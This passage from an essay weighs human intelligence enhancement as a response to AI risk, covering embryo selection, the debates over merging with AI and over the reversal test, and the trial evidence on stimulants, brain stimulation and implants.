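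Benson-Tilsen prefers the rival route, genetic selection, because billions of living people already provide evidence about which genes go with higher intelligence. In the simplest version, parents using IVF test several embryos and choose one with promising genes. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, calculated from the science of 2016–17 that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most about nine IQ points. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expected "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years. A more ambitious version would repeat the selection over many generations of embryos in the laboratory. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* reports that this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations (one is 15 points on an IQ test), but that the main obstacle is producing eggs and sperm from embryonic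 stem cells. The AI researcher Beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, allows 15 to 30 years to develop and deploy the technology, at least 20 for the first children to mature, and some more for them to solve the problem, for a total of roughly 40 to 50 years. Benson-Tilsen concedes that the genetic route is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years.

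He still thinks slow methods are worth speeding up, and uses some arithmetic to show why. Suppose that AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, that its arrival means extinction, and that enhanced people would remove the danger as soon as they were ready. The chance of getting through 40 years without AGI is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. For 50 years it is about 8 per cent. Having enhanced people ready in 40 years instead of 50 would therefore raise humanity's chance of survival by about five percentage points. If the yearly chance of AGI is 10 per cent, the benefit falls to about one point.

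The calculation is correct, but its result depends heavily on the yearly chance. At 20 per cent, the same ten years are worth about a hundredth of a point. Benson-Tilsen defends longer timelines on the grounds that AI gets most of its abilities from imitating human work and is poor at producing good new concepts. That argument is harder to maintain now that AI models have settled famous open problems in mathematics.

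This case for enhancement relies heavily on a ban because a ban would lower the yearly chance. A ban also depends on enhancement. Benson-Tilsen compares a pause without a long-term plan to bailing water out of a boat without patching the hull.

### Whether the gains would be large enough

Benson-Tilsen wants what he calls strong amplification. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA is human intelligence amplification), he describes this as a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius or a genius into a world-class one. He knows of no method likely to do this for adults. In his notes on the grant round, he says he can't see how to greatly increase the number of brain connections, or how the extra connections would make someone much more intelligent. Gene editing would have to reach cells throughout the brain, which nobody knows how to do well, and the periods when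 many of the relevant genes matter have passed by adulthood. Drugs that returned neurons to a more childlike state might damage what the person had learned, or cause mental illness.

Shulman is doubtful for a similar reason, arguing that much of the variation in people's abilities arises during early brain development. So the only method that might be strong is slow. A ban lasting several decades could give it enough time to work. Without a ban, it is hard to see how any method would produce researchers more capable than Einstein in time.

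IQ may also be the wrong thing to raise. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that several million people have an IQ above 145 and observed that almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. The commenter concluded that strategic judgement, meaning seeing which problems matter and acting on them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. This is weak evidence, since most people of any intelligence have jobs and interests they would rather not give up, but it is a reason to doubt that smarter people would turn to alignment on their own. Benson-Tilsen hopes that if enhancement becomes common enough, some enhanced people will also happen to be wise, patient and sane.

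### Would smarter people just build AI faster?

AI companies pay very well, and the work suits people who like hard technical puzzles, so many enhanced people would presumably join them. Benson-Tilsen himself wrote the fullest version of this objection in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, although he doesn't believe every argument he lists there.

The worry is that enhancement would speed up AI research more than regulation. Extra intelligence helps most where progress depends on difficult new ideas, as it does in basic AI research. Regulation depends more on explaining, persuading and negotiating. Legislators need time to absorb a danger, and most of them would have been born too early to benefit from enhancement.

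Alignment research needs ideas, but it may benefit less from extra talent than other AI research does. Many teams trying to make AI more capable can run experiments at the same time, see what works and combine their results. Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important alignment problems appear only in AI systems that don't exist yet, so alignment researchers can't test their ideas in the same way. They also have to understand why earlier approaches failed before they can usefully start.

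Even boosting alignment and capabilities research equally might not help, because if alignment is on course to lose the race, speeding up both only makes it lose sooner. Benson-Tilsen also compares people who become more capable without becoming wiser to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not the self-control.

He replies in an earlier essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, written as tsvibt (2025), where he applies the "reversal test", which Bostrom helped devise, and considers whether making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. He thinks it would not. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so a higher level is probably safer. But anyone who holds the objection may think it would, since a less intelligent humanity would presumably have taken longer to build advanced AI. Institutions have also more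 or less adapted to people as they are, so the present level could be safer than it looks.

His better reply is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Curing a patient through surgery takes far more knowledge than cutting one open. AI developers can try something, fail and try again, while the people who have to make a superintelligence safe may get only one attempt. If so, they have to work out more in advance, and extra intelligence should help them more than it helps developers. This argument conflicts with the claim that AI research uses talent more efficiently, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

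Benson-Tilsen also hopes that smarter AI researchers would recognise the danger early and stop, like the person in his example who is so used to exponential growth that the first thousand cases of a pandemic frighten her. If large numbers of obviously brilliant people refused to build AGI, others would also find it harder to dismiss the warnings. He admits that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs, especially when their salaries depend on it. Most of the current leaders of AI research, who are already very intelligent, have continued their work.

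His weakest reply is to the objection that society steers its smartest people into dangerous work. He answers that fixing society is a hard problem that needs more intelligence. He could say the same about almost any objection to enhancement, so the reply can't show that this one is mistaken.

A ban would answer much of the objection by closing the large AI projects that enhanced people might otherwise join. It would be harder to enforce against basic research, which needs only ordinary computers and conversation. Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to speed up this kind of research the most.

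### Whether enhanced people would be on everyone else's side

Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned". An enhanced researcher would have much the same brain and emotions as other people, and they expect others could tell whether she was kind. Beren thinks this is backwards. People are known to want power and status, to deceive one another and to become worse when they get power. Engineers can copy an AI, edit it, return it to an earlier state and read some of its reasoning, but they can't do any of this with a person, and an experiment in raising better humans takes 20 years.

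Part of that advantage is shrinking. In its December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The disagreement is also partly about scale. Beren imagines about ten million genetically engineered people a year, with IQs perhaps in the 300s, who would soon run the economy. Yudkowsky and Soares want a modestly enhanced group of researchers, and they admit that even this group might try to seize power. As safeguards, they propose choosing people who are already visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution.

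Those safeguards require someone to control who gets enhanced. Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting access would be largely unworkable and ethically fraught, and he assumes enhancement would be open to everyone, including people who would use it to build AI.

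## The case for constraining machines and leaving minds alone

Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt advanced AI and also make some people smarter. Other critics want to restrain the machines and leave human minds as they are. Some think merging with AI would destroy the humanity it is meant to save, and others think it wrongly puts the burden of change on people. More moderate critics welcome brain implants, but only for patients.

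### Torres on the merge as extinction

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, criticises Altman's essay on the merge and, even more strongly, his 2016 interview with *The New Yorker*. In the interview, Altman described the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge as uploading people's brains into the cloud, and added "I'd love that". Two years later, Altman signed up with the start-up Nectome to have his brain digitised when he dies.

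In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Torres describes uploaded minds as having no bodies and never aging. They could pass memories and personality traits directly to one another, until the boundaries between individuals became porous. Torres concludes that they would be a new species, "digital posthumans". If everyone uploaded, *Homo sapiens* would be gone. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres therefore argues that Altman's way of avoiding human extinction would itself bring it about.

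Many people would refuse to upload, and some supporters of radical enhancement expect them to live alongside the posthumans. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres calls this the "coexistence view" and finds it wholly implausible, because unmodified people would have no economic, scientific or political use and would take up resources that posthumans could spend on their own projects. On this argument, the species would end even if only some people merged.

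That prediction is confident, given that no posthumans exist yet. People look after many things they have no use for, and the first posthumans would presumably have parents and friends who had stayed human. But if Torres is right, the same reasoning applies to a superintelligence with no human ancestry, and refusing to merge would not protect anyone from it. Torres accepts this and calls for boycotts, protests and political pressure to stop the race to build one.

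### When a changed descendant stops being human

Torres's argument is strongest against uploading and much weaker against implants. Noland Arbaugh is as human as he was before he received his Neuralink implant. Many small steps separate him from a mind running on a server, and no single step obviously creates a new species. The two ends still differ, even without a sharp line between them, but anyone who uses the argument against the early steps must show that they lead to the last one.

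People who say they oppose human extinction may not all want to preserve the species. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, separates a narrow meaning of "humanity", which covers only *Homo sapiens*, from a broad one that includes any successors, even non-biological ones. Someone who uses the broad meaning could oppose human extinction and still want to replace *Homo sapiens*.

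In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns gives some reasons to doubt the narrow meaning of the word. She imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would survive, but without complex language, art or science, and many people would say that humanity had ended. She also considers a version in which people lose their intelligence by depending too much on technology. That version should worry anyone who plans to leave minds alone while machines do the thinking. If humanity consists of abilities, achievements and flourishing, it could in principle continue without any humans, perhaps as uploaded minds that still wrote music and argued about justice.

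Torres could reply that minds that had blended together might no longer be separate enough to have social relationships, which are part of the flourishing Finneron-Burns describes. Not wanting to be absorbed is a more natural objection to uploading than a point about biological classification, although it depends on a speculative picture of uploaded life.

Torres also distinguishes going extinct, which involves deaths and suffering, from being extinct, which some philosophers think is worse because it rules out all future people. A slow, voluntary merge might involve no early deaths, and it would leave successors whose lives could be good. A critic who calls this a catastrophe must either value *Homo sapiens* for its own sake or show that the merge would not be voluntary and open to all. Torres expects the billionaires who control the technology to keep most people out.

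### The argument from responsibility

According to the argument from responsibility, companies should limit their AI systems because they chose to build them, and people who had no part in that choice should not have to alter their brains to cope with the result. Similarly, if a chemical company polluted a town's river and then offered to sell the residents more resistant kidneys, the residents could reasonably tell the company to stop polluting, even if the kidneys worked.

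Beren's point that engineers can undo changes to an AI but not to a person also supports this argument. If somebody has to run risky experiments on minds, this is a reason to run them on artificial ones.

The political philosopher Michael Sandel calls changing human nature to fit the world "the deepest form of disempowerment", in a passage from his book on enhancement that appears in Sulmasy's *The Case Against Perfection II* (2007). He thinks it distracts people from criticising the world and weakens their impulse to improve it. An office worker who got an implant to keep up with software would be treating the software's pace, which some company chose, as a fact of nature.

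The people responsible for acting may not do so. Altman and Musk expect somebody to build superintelligence whatever the critics say, and if they are right, a duty to hold back won't protect anybody. But enhancement has the same problem, because its stronger methods are too slow to help unless somebody restrains AI first. A world that can restrain AI also has less need of those methods, at least while the restraint lasts.

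### Sandel on the drive to mastery

Sandel's best-known argument against enhancement would apply even if AI did not exist. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) wrote mainly about genetic engineering and began by rejecting the usual objections. He argued that unfairness can't be the fundamental problem with enhanced athletes, because some athletes have always had better genes than others. He also argued that a child's right to an open future can't explain what is wrong with enhancement, because no child chooses her own genes and the objection wouldn't apply to adults who enhance themselves.

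Sandel thinks the problem with enhancement is the "drive to mastery", the wish to remake nature, including human nature, to serve human purposes. People who give in to it forget that their talents are partly gifts, which they can develop but did not make. Parents learn this by loving children whose qualities they did not choose. Sandel calls this attitude "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William F. May. He admits that the attitude is partly religious but thinks losing it would also do harm that a secular person should recognise.

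One such harm is that people would become responsible for far more. A coach can blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place, and with enhancement could also blame the player for being too short. Sandel reports that players on some sports teams already criticised teammates for "playing naked" when they took the field without stimulants. Enhancement would also weaken solidarity. If talent is luck, talented people have a reason to share what it earns them, but people who chose and paid for their abilities may feel they owe nothing to anyone.

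Sandel called steroids and stimulants "a bid for compliance" with the demands of a competitive society. That describes the wish to keep up with AI rather well, and the point about blame also applies. Once a safe implant existed, an employer could blame a worker for not having one.

The argument has trouble separating medicine from enhancement. Sandel says that healing honours nature because it lets natural capacities flourish, whereas enhancement overrides them. Sulmasy, a physician and Franciscan friar, complained that this contrast between perfecting what is given and distorting it merely restates the question. Sandel concedes that a drug for the ordinary memory loss of middle age would count as both healing and enhancement. He is more consistent about tutoring and other high-pressure child-rearing. Asked why parents may buy lessons but not genes, he answers that buying lessons is often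 a mistake too.

It is harder to decide how much weight to give these concerns. Less humility and weaker solidarity are real losses, but most people would accept them if a few enhanced researchers could prevent a catastrophe. Sandel wasn't addressing that choice. Crooked Timber's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) also points out that he doesn't explicitly call for a ban on enhancement. And building a superintelligence seems a much purer example of the drive to mastery than taking modafinil, so his argument gives at least as much reason to restrain AI companies as to restrain enhancement.

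### Treating patients and stopping there

People with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a brainstem stroke, are fully conscious but can't speak or move. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on MIT's computing website, argues that withholding AI-driven implants from such patients is not neutral. With most communication aids, people with severe speech disorders can produce 10 to 15 words a minute. An implant that Willett and colleagues tested reached 62, although it got nearly a quarter of the words wrong.

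The essay supports only devices that clinicians supervise and sets enhancement aside. That makes sense given the same figures, since a healthy person who had the same surgery would get a slower, less accurate version of something she can already do.

Even for patients, the essay asks for strict limits. A stimulator that keeps learning could drift unnoticed from the behaviour its doctors approved, so it should stay within a preset range of voltages and frequencies. Implants should decode brain signals on the device and send out only the resulting commands. Unless the patient agrees to more, commercial devices should read only from areas that control movement. Those areas carry what she is trying to do or say, while other regions carry private thoughts.

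This last rule is clearer than the line between treatment and enhancement, but it doesn't replace that line, because a healthy gamer could use a motor cortex device that met every one of these conditions. The essay recommends "a priority on restorative therapies over enhancement", which tells researchers what to work on first but doesn't explain what would be wrong with enhancement once the therapies worked.

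### The reversal test

Defenders of enhancement can ask why human abilities should stay where they happen to be. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord turned this challenge into a test for status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the current one. They suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from this bias.

Their evidence includes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Most people in each group apparently liked the service they were used to. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep their less reliable service and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one.

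Applied to a safe, affordable treatment that would slightly raise everyone's reasoning ability, the test runs as follows:

1. A critic judges that the small rise would do more harm than good.
2. Ask the critic about an equally small fall.
3. If the critic welcomes the fall, the view is consistent and the test has nothing more to add.
4. If the critic rejects both, he is claiming that the present level is a local optimum, a point from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. Most points on a curve are not like that, so he owes an explanation.
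5. If he has none, status quo bias becomes a likely reason for his view.

Benson-Tilsen used the test on critics who fear that smarter people would build dangerous AI sooner. These critics might welcome a small fall in intelligence because it would slow AI companies down, but the people supervising AI would also miss more errors, and medicine would advance more slowly. Hardly anyone would add a little lead to the drinking water to make that trade. The critics must then explain why raising intelligence would also do more harm than good.

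Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations. First, evolution may already have tuned the trait, as it probably has the size of the heart relative to the body. But reasoning now serves purposes that life on the savanna never required, and it matters less today that a bigger brain requires more food and makes childbirth more dangerous. Second, the burdens of the transition may outweigh the benefits, but they are temporary, while the benefits last. Third, the outcome is uncertain, though it could also turn out better than anyone expects. Finally, a person might change so much that she in effect becomes somebody else. Bostrom and Ord reply that children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks that is bad for them.

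They add a second version, the double reversal test, for critics who still rely on one of these explanations. In it, poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy permanently improves reasoning by just enough to cancel the damage, and nearly everyone would want it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. If it would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this, the higher level of intelligence must be acceptable, and it is hard to see why people shouldn't have raised their intelligence to that level directly.

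The test has limits, some of which Bostrom and Ord state. It deals only with consequences, so it can't refute someone who thinks altering human nature is wrong whatever the results. They note that Sandel may pass it, because he seems to think parents should have less control over their children's traits than they do now. A critic can also reject the assumption that only bias leads people to favour what exists. The philosopher G. A. Cohen held that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Crooked Timber's reviewer shares that outlook and so found Sandel's scepticism congenial.

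Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since it is less surprising if the best level lies somewhere within a wide range. The merge is a very large change, and uploading isn't a change along a scale at all. So the test supports a modest improvement in reasoning much better than it supports Altman's or Musk's plans, and it does little to weaken Torres's argument. It also doesn't address the objection that, even if a small rise would be good, limiting AI is a better use of the same money and effort.

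Bostrom and Ord's example most challenges the therapy-only view, which supports raising people's abilities to the normal level but no further. Its supporters need to explain why the benefits should end there. Their best answer is the risk to healthy people. Bostrom and Ord exclude that risk by assuming that the treatment is medically safe, but no existing brain implant meets that assumption.

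## Do drugs, stimulation and implants improve reasoning in healthy people?

In their thought experiment, Bostrom and Ord assume a treatment that works. Researchers have run many trials to test whether any existing method works in healthy adults. Most of these trials measure one narrow capacity at a time, such as recalling a list of words or reacting quickly to a signal, because these are easy to score. Very few test the kind of thinking that alignment researchers do in their work.

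Trials often report an effect size. This is the difference between the average scores with and without the treatment, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out people's scores are. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

### Stimulants and wakefulness drugs

*Beyond attention*, a 2026 paper on methylphenidate and dishonesty, cites a global survey in which 14 per cent of respondents had taken drugs such as methylphenidate in the past year to improve their thinking, up from 5 per cent in 2015.

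*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of modafinil, methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine. The volunteers were mostly in their twenties, weren't short of sleep, and took cognitive tests within a few hours of a dose.

Methylphenidate had the largest overall effect, with an effect size of 0.21. It improved recall, sustained attention (staying alert through a long task) and inhibitory control (holding back an automatic response). It had no detectable effect on selective attention, switching between tasks or working memory (holding information in mind for a short time). Modafinil had an overall effect size of 0.12 and clearly improved only updating (replacing old items in working memory with new ones).

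Methylphenidate's 0.21 is a fairly typical result, and percentiles make it easier to picture. If scores follow a bell curve, the drug would lift a person from the exact middle to a point 0.21 standard deviations higher. About 58 per cent of people on placebo score below that point, so she would move from the 50th percentile to the 58th. Someone on the drug would outscore a randomly chosen person on placebo about 56 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives these results for the effects that reached statistical significance:

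| Drug and capacity | Effect size | New percentile of a person who starts at the 50th |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate, all tests | 0.21 | 58th |
| Methylphenidate, recall | 0.43 | 67th |
| Methylphenidate, sustained attention | 0.42 | 66th |
| Methylphenidate, inhibitory control | 0.27 | 61st |
| Modafinil, all tests | 0.12 | 55th |
| Modafinil, updating | 0.28 | 61st |

These tests don't measure IQ, but 0.21 standard deviations on an IQ scale would be about three points. Benson-Tilsen's "strong amplification" starts at 30.

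The true effects may be smaller still. Roberts and colleagues left out 22 papers that didn't report usable figures, and many had found no benefit. The result for inhibitory control also stops being significant if any one of four studies is removed. Modafinil's overall effect was reliably below 0.2, the smallest effect the researchers considered worth detecting.

They conclude that dextroamphetamine "produces no improvements in cognition" and that researchers can probably stop investigating it, which is harder to accept. Its average effect was 0.21, the same as methylphenidate's, but the studies disagreed so much that the true figure could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to 0.47. The results therefore leave open whether the drug works.

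Other trials suggest why users think more highly of these drugs than researchers do. *Enhancement stimulants* (2013) describes a trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that found no effect on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and other abilities. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* (2016) reports that the drug didn't improve performance either, but that the volunteers felt better. A student who feels alert and cheerful could easily conclude that she is also thinking well.

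The evidence that the drugs help is stronger for tired people. Roberts and colleagues excluded sleep-deprived volunteers but note that an earlier meta-analysis (a study that pools other studies' results) found modafinil more helpful to people who had missed sleep. However, *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, concludes that drugs are no more effective than computer training, exercise or sleep.

### More effort, lower quality

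Pressing a button at the right moment isn't much like solving a hard problem, so Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave people the knapsack problem. Participants chose from a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and tried to pack the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit.

Suppose a knapsack holds 10 kilograms. One item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth £9, and two others weigh 5 kilograms each and are worth £7 each. The best choice is the two lighter items, which are worth £14 together. Someone who uses the obvious method, starting with the item worth the most per kilogram, takes the £9 item and has no room for another. The experiment used up to 12 items, which give 4,096 possible combinations, so a person needs a systematic way of searching. Planning a delivery route is difficult for much the same reason.

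Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 came to the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. On each visit they took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. They then tried eight knapsack problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt.

The volunteers found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change that. But when they took a drug, the average value of what they packed was slightly lower, even though they worked harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones after a placebo. They also added or removed items about six more times per attempt on methylphenidate, and about seven more times on dextroamphetamine. Modafinil produced smaller increases that could have been chance.

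Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of this effort as the value gained per move, and it fell on all three drugs. People's first full knapsack also had less in common with the best possible one, which suggests they chose items more haphazardly. Some of the extra effort presumably went into repairing this worse start. These results fit the brain scans by Kay and colleagues, in which stimulants changed networks for arousal and reward but not those for attention.

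The most alarming result is that people who did better than average on placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs, and vice versa. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, would bring people closer to the average but wouldn't normally send them past it. The result still needs repeating in a larger group. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine act on the brain in similar ways, yet people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other. That is hard to explain if the pattern reflects something stable about each person.

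A more recent trial tested whether methylphenidate improves exam results, as students hope. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, had 75 university students study four short texts for 35 minutes and sit a 60-question exam on them the next day. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and the third took only placebos. The groups' average grades were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4 out of 10, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

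The title claims a little too much. With about 25 people per group, a trial can reliably detect only large effects, of around 0.8. The students who took the drug before the exam did 0.6 of a grade better than the placebo group, an effect size of about 0.4. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is as large as the best results in Roberts and colleagues' meta-analysis. The trial makes a dramatic benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

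### Whether a single session of weak current does anything

Researchers had published hundreds of papers on transcranial direct current stimulation, the weak current described earlier, and companies were selling home kits before anyone had established that it worked. In 2015 Jared Horvath, Jason Forte and Olivia Carter pooled the results of single sessions in healthy adults. They made 59 comparisons, covering memory, language and other abilities, and found no reliable effect in any of them.

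Many of the individual studies had reported significant effects. Horvath said in IEEE Spectrum's *Brain hackers beware* that all 20 studies of working memory had found an effect, but one might have found better accuracy, another faster reactions and a third more confidence. When he combined the studies, the effects "just canceled each other out".

The original findings may have been flukes. A team that measures ten unrelated outcomes has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one "significant" result from a treatment that does nothing. Or the effects may be real but specific to certain electrode positions and tasks, so that averaging across studies hides them. A critic quoted in BPS Research Digest took the second view and said he might not have pooled the same studies.

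To decide whether an intervention works, researchers need to state in advance which result should improve, then test it in a large group. *Prefrontal tDCS fails to modulate memory retrieval in younger and older adults* reports such a trial, with 150 younger and 91 older adults. The researchers varied several factors that could have mattered, including the time of day, the difficulty of the task and whether it used words or pictures, and found no effect of stimulation on memory.

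More sessions don't obviously help. In *Efficacy of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) on Cognition, Anxiety, and Mobility* (2023), older people received tDCS twice a week for two months, but their cognitive scores improved no more than those of people who got fake stimulation or did crosswords. This trial had only 42 participants, so it is much weaker evidence than the larger one. Still, any claim that tDCS improves memory now needs to specify the conditions under which it does.

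### Rhythmic stimulation and memory in older people

The most impressive results come from a different technique, in which the current changes direction many times a second. The aim is to make groups of neurons fire in time with the current and so strengthen a rhythm the brain already uses.

In *Long-lasting, dissociable improvements in working memory and long-term memory in older adults* (2022), Grover, Wen and colleagues tried this on 150 people aged 65 to 88. In the first experiment, 60 of them heard lists of 20 words and repeated as many as they could right after each list. People usually remember the start and end of a list best. A common theory is that the first words have already entered long-term memory, while the last ones are still in working memory.

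One group received stimulation at 60 cycles a second over the prefrontal cortex, another received it at four cycles a second over the parietal cortex, further back, and a third received fake stimulation. The 20-minute sessions took place on four days in a row. The prefrontal group got better at recalling the first words, and the parietal group got better at recalling the last ones. Compared with fake stimulation, the effect sizes on the fourth day were 1.07 and 1.47, respectively. A month later, both were still a little over 0.7.

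Grover and colleagues then swapped the frequencies between the two brain areas in 60 new volunteers, and the benefit disappeared. This is good evidence against a placebo effect, since the volunteers could hardly have known which frequency was meant for which area. A third experiment, with 30 people, reproduced the main pattern over three days, but no group received fake stimulation.

An effect size of 1.47 would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 93rd, far more than nearly anything else in this field has achieved, and it may be an overestimate. The groups had 20 people or fewer, and estimates from small groups often shrink when others repeat the work. Everybody was at least 65 and practised the same kind of task every day, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect on a healthy 30-year-old, and even less about the effect on reasoning.

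Later results are mixed. *Boosting working memory in the elderly* (2024) reports a benefit in older people that grew over repeated sessions and was largest at the tenth. *Dual-site theta stimulation modulates connectivity, but not sequence memory in older adults* (Ehrhardt, Lodema and colleagues, 2026) reports that stimulation changed how brain areas worked together but did not improve memory for sequences.

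*Theta Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation Is Not Effective in Improving Working Memory* (Kasanov, Dorogina and Mushtaq, 2025) reports two experiments in which stimulating a region near the midline of the frontal lobes produced no improvement. *Repetitive Gamma-tACS Improves the Reaction Times of Healthy Young Adults* (Rosato, Sala and colleagues, 2025) gave 35 people three sessions of real or fake stimulation and found that real stimulation led to faster reactions on a test of working memory. *Long-term effects of bifrontal transcranial alternating current stimulation on verbal working memory* (Raviv, Mashal and Meiron, 2025) found no gain in 30 people immediately after five sessions, but found one four weeks later.

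One trial found a benefit in speed and another found one only after a month, which looks a lot like the pattern Horvath described. A delayed benefit is still possible, since the brain may need time to change. None of these trials is large enough to settle the matter.

*Dual transcranial electromagnetic stimulation of the precuneus boosts human long-term memory* (2025) tested whether adding rhythmic current to magnetic stimulation helped people remember which names went with which faces. Immediate recall was 26.7 per cent with the combination and 17.5 per cent with magnetic stimulation and a fake current, and the advantage was still there a week later. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 82.5 per cent, which is correct but amounts to about nine extra correct answers in every hundred. The experiment that included the one-week test had ten participants.

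### Electrical noise and learning arithmetic

Some researchers apply a current that varies at random instead of one that strengthens a rhythm, on the theory that a little noise can push neurons that are almost ready to fire over the threshold. In *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation* (Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025), 72 adults aged 18 to 30 practised arithmetic for 30 minutes a day over five days. Some problems required them to apply a new procedure ("calculation"), while others only required them to memorise answers ("drill"). A third of the volunteers received noise stimulation over the prefrontal cortex, a third received it over the parietal cortex, and a third received fake stimulation.

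Prefrontal stimulation made people faster at calculation but not at drill, and parietal stimulation had no reliable effect on either. The researchers had predicted a gain in speed from prefrontal stimulation before they started, so they didn't pick this result out of many afterwards. Their statistical model estimates that people given prefrontal stimulation were about half a second faster at the start, when the group given fake stimulation took around three seconds to answer.

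In the same model, the gap narrowed over the days, although this trend fell just short of significance. If the trend is real, stimulation gave people an early advantage more than it raised their final level. An earlier study, *Long-Term Enhancement of Brain Function and Cognition* (2013), found that noise sped up the learning of both calculation and drill, but only the calculation result appeared in both studies.

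Not all the volunteers benefited. Before the training, the researchers scanned everyone to measure the strength of the connection between the frontal and parietal areas, meaning how closely their activity rose and fell together. Among people given fake stimulation, those with a stronger connection learned calculation better. Among people given prefrontal noise stimulation, those with a weaker connection did as well as those with a strong one, or better.

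Some volunteers did worse with stimulation than similar people did without it. This happened when the connection grew stronger over the week while levels of GABA, a chemical that quiets neurons, fell. A clinic could measure someone's connection before treatment but couldn't know in advance how their brain would change during the week.

### Implants tested in patients

Surgeons don't put electrodes into healthy brains for research, so every result on implants comes from patients. The best-known result concerns the hippocampus, which helps turn short-term memories into long-term ones. LaGrandeur (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Emerging Technology for Brain Enhancement*, describes the principle behind a memory prosthesis that Theodore Berger's team developed at the University of Southern California. A mathematical model predicts how a healthy hippocampus would process an experience, and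 the device is meant to make up for what the damaged one fails to do.

Robert Hampson of Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center, Berger and their colleagues tested this approach in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. According to Nautilus' *We’ve Got News for You About Supercharging Your Brain* (2022), their short- and long-term memory improved by 36 per cent on average. Someone who used to remember 10 pictures would remember 13 or 14.

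In 2021, Ishita Basu, Alik Widge and their colleagues reported a study of cognitive control, the ability to override a habitual response in favour of a better one. They worked with patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to monitor epilepsy. Stimulating the internal capsule, a bundle of fibres that carries signals to and from the frontal lobes, helped the patients respond faster on a task full of misleading cues. The stimulation worked better when a computer switched it on only after detecting a lapse in control.

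These achievements don't show that an implant would improve a healthy person's abilities. Epilepsy often damages memory, especially when seizures begin near the hippocampus, and drugs for epilepsy can slow thinking. An implant might therefore only restore some of what patients have lost. That would help them a great deal, but a healthy person might gain nothing and would still run the risks of surgery, which include infection and bleeding.

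### Gains that stay with the practised task

People who supervise AI can't practise for problems nobody has seen before. To help them, an enhancement would have to improve abilities that carry over to new work, an effect psychologists call transfer. The record on transfer is poor. In *Longitudinal Neurostimulation in Older Adults Improves Working Memory*, Jones, Stephens and colleagues (2015) note that memory training generally improves performance on the trained tasks for a while but does little for other tasks. They hoped that adding stimulation would make the gains last.

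The arithmetic experiments had the same problem. The volunteers who learned faster with electrical noise in 2013 did no better than the others on tests of mental rotation and attention. Zacharopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that their stimulation had improved working memory, which calculation depends on. They suspect the stimulation improved sustained attention instead. If so, it might also help with other demanding tasks, but they haven't tested this.

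Drugs seem to have the same problem, even though they don't depend on practice. Bowman and colleagues gave their volunteers a standard set of computer tests as well as the knapsack problems, and a drug's effect on a volunteer's test scores didn't predict its effect on her problem-solving. This weakens the usual argument for these drugs, which is that if they improve someone's score on a memory test, they will also improve her work in the office. Sambeth and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their exam.

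Alertness is the most likely exception. People who are falling asleep do nearly everything badly, so a drug that keeps them awake should help with nearly all of it, at least until they have to make up the lost sleep.

### Larger gains for people who start low

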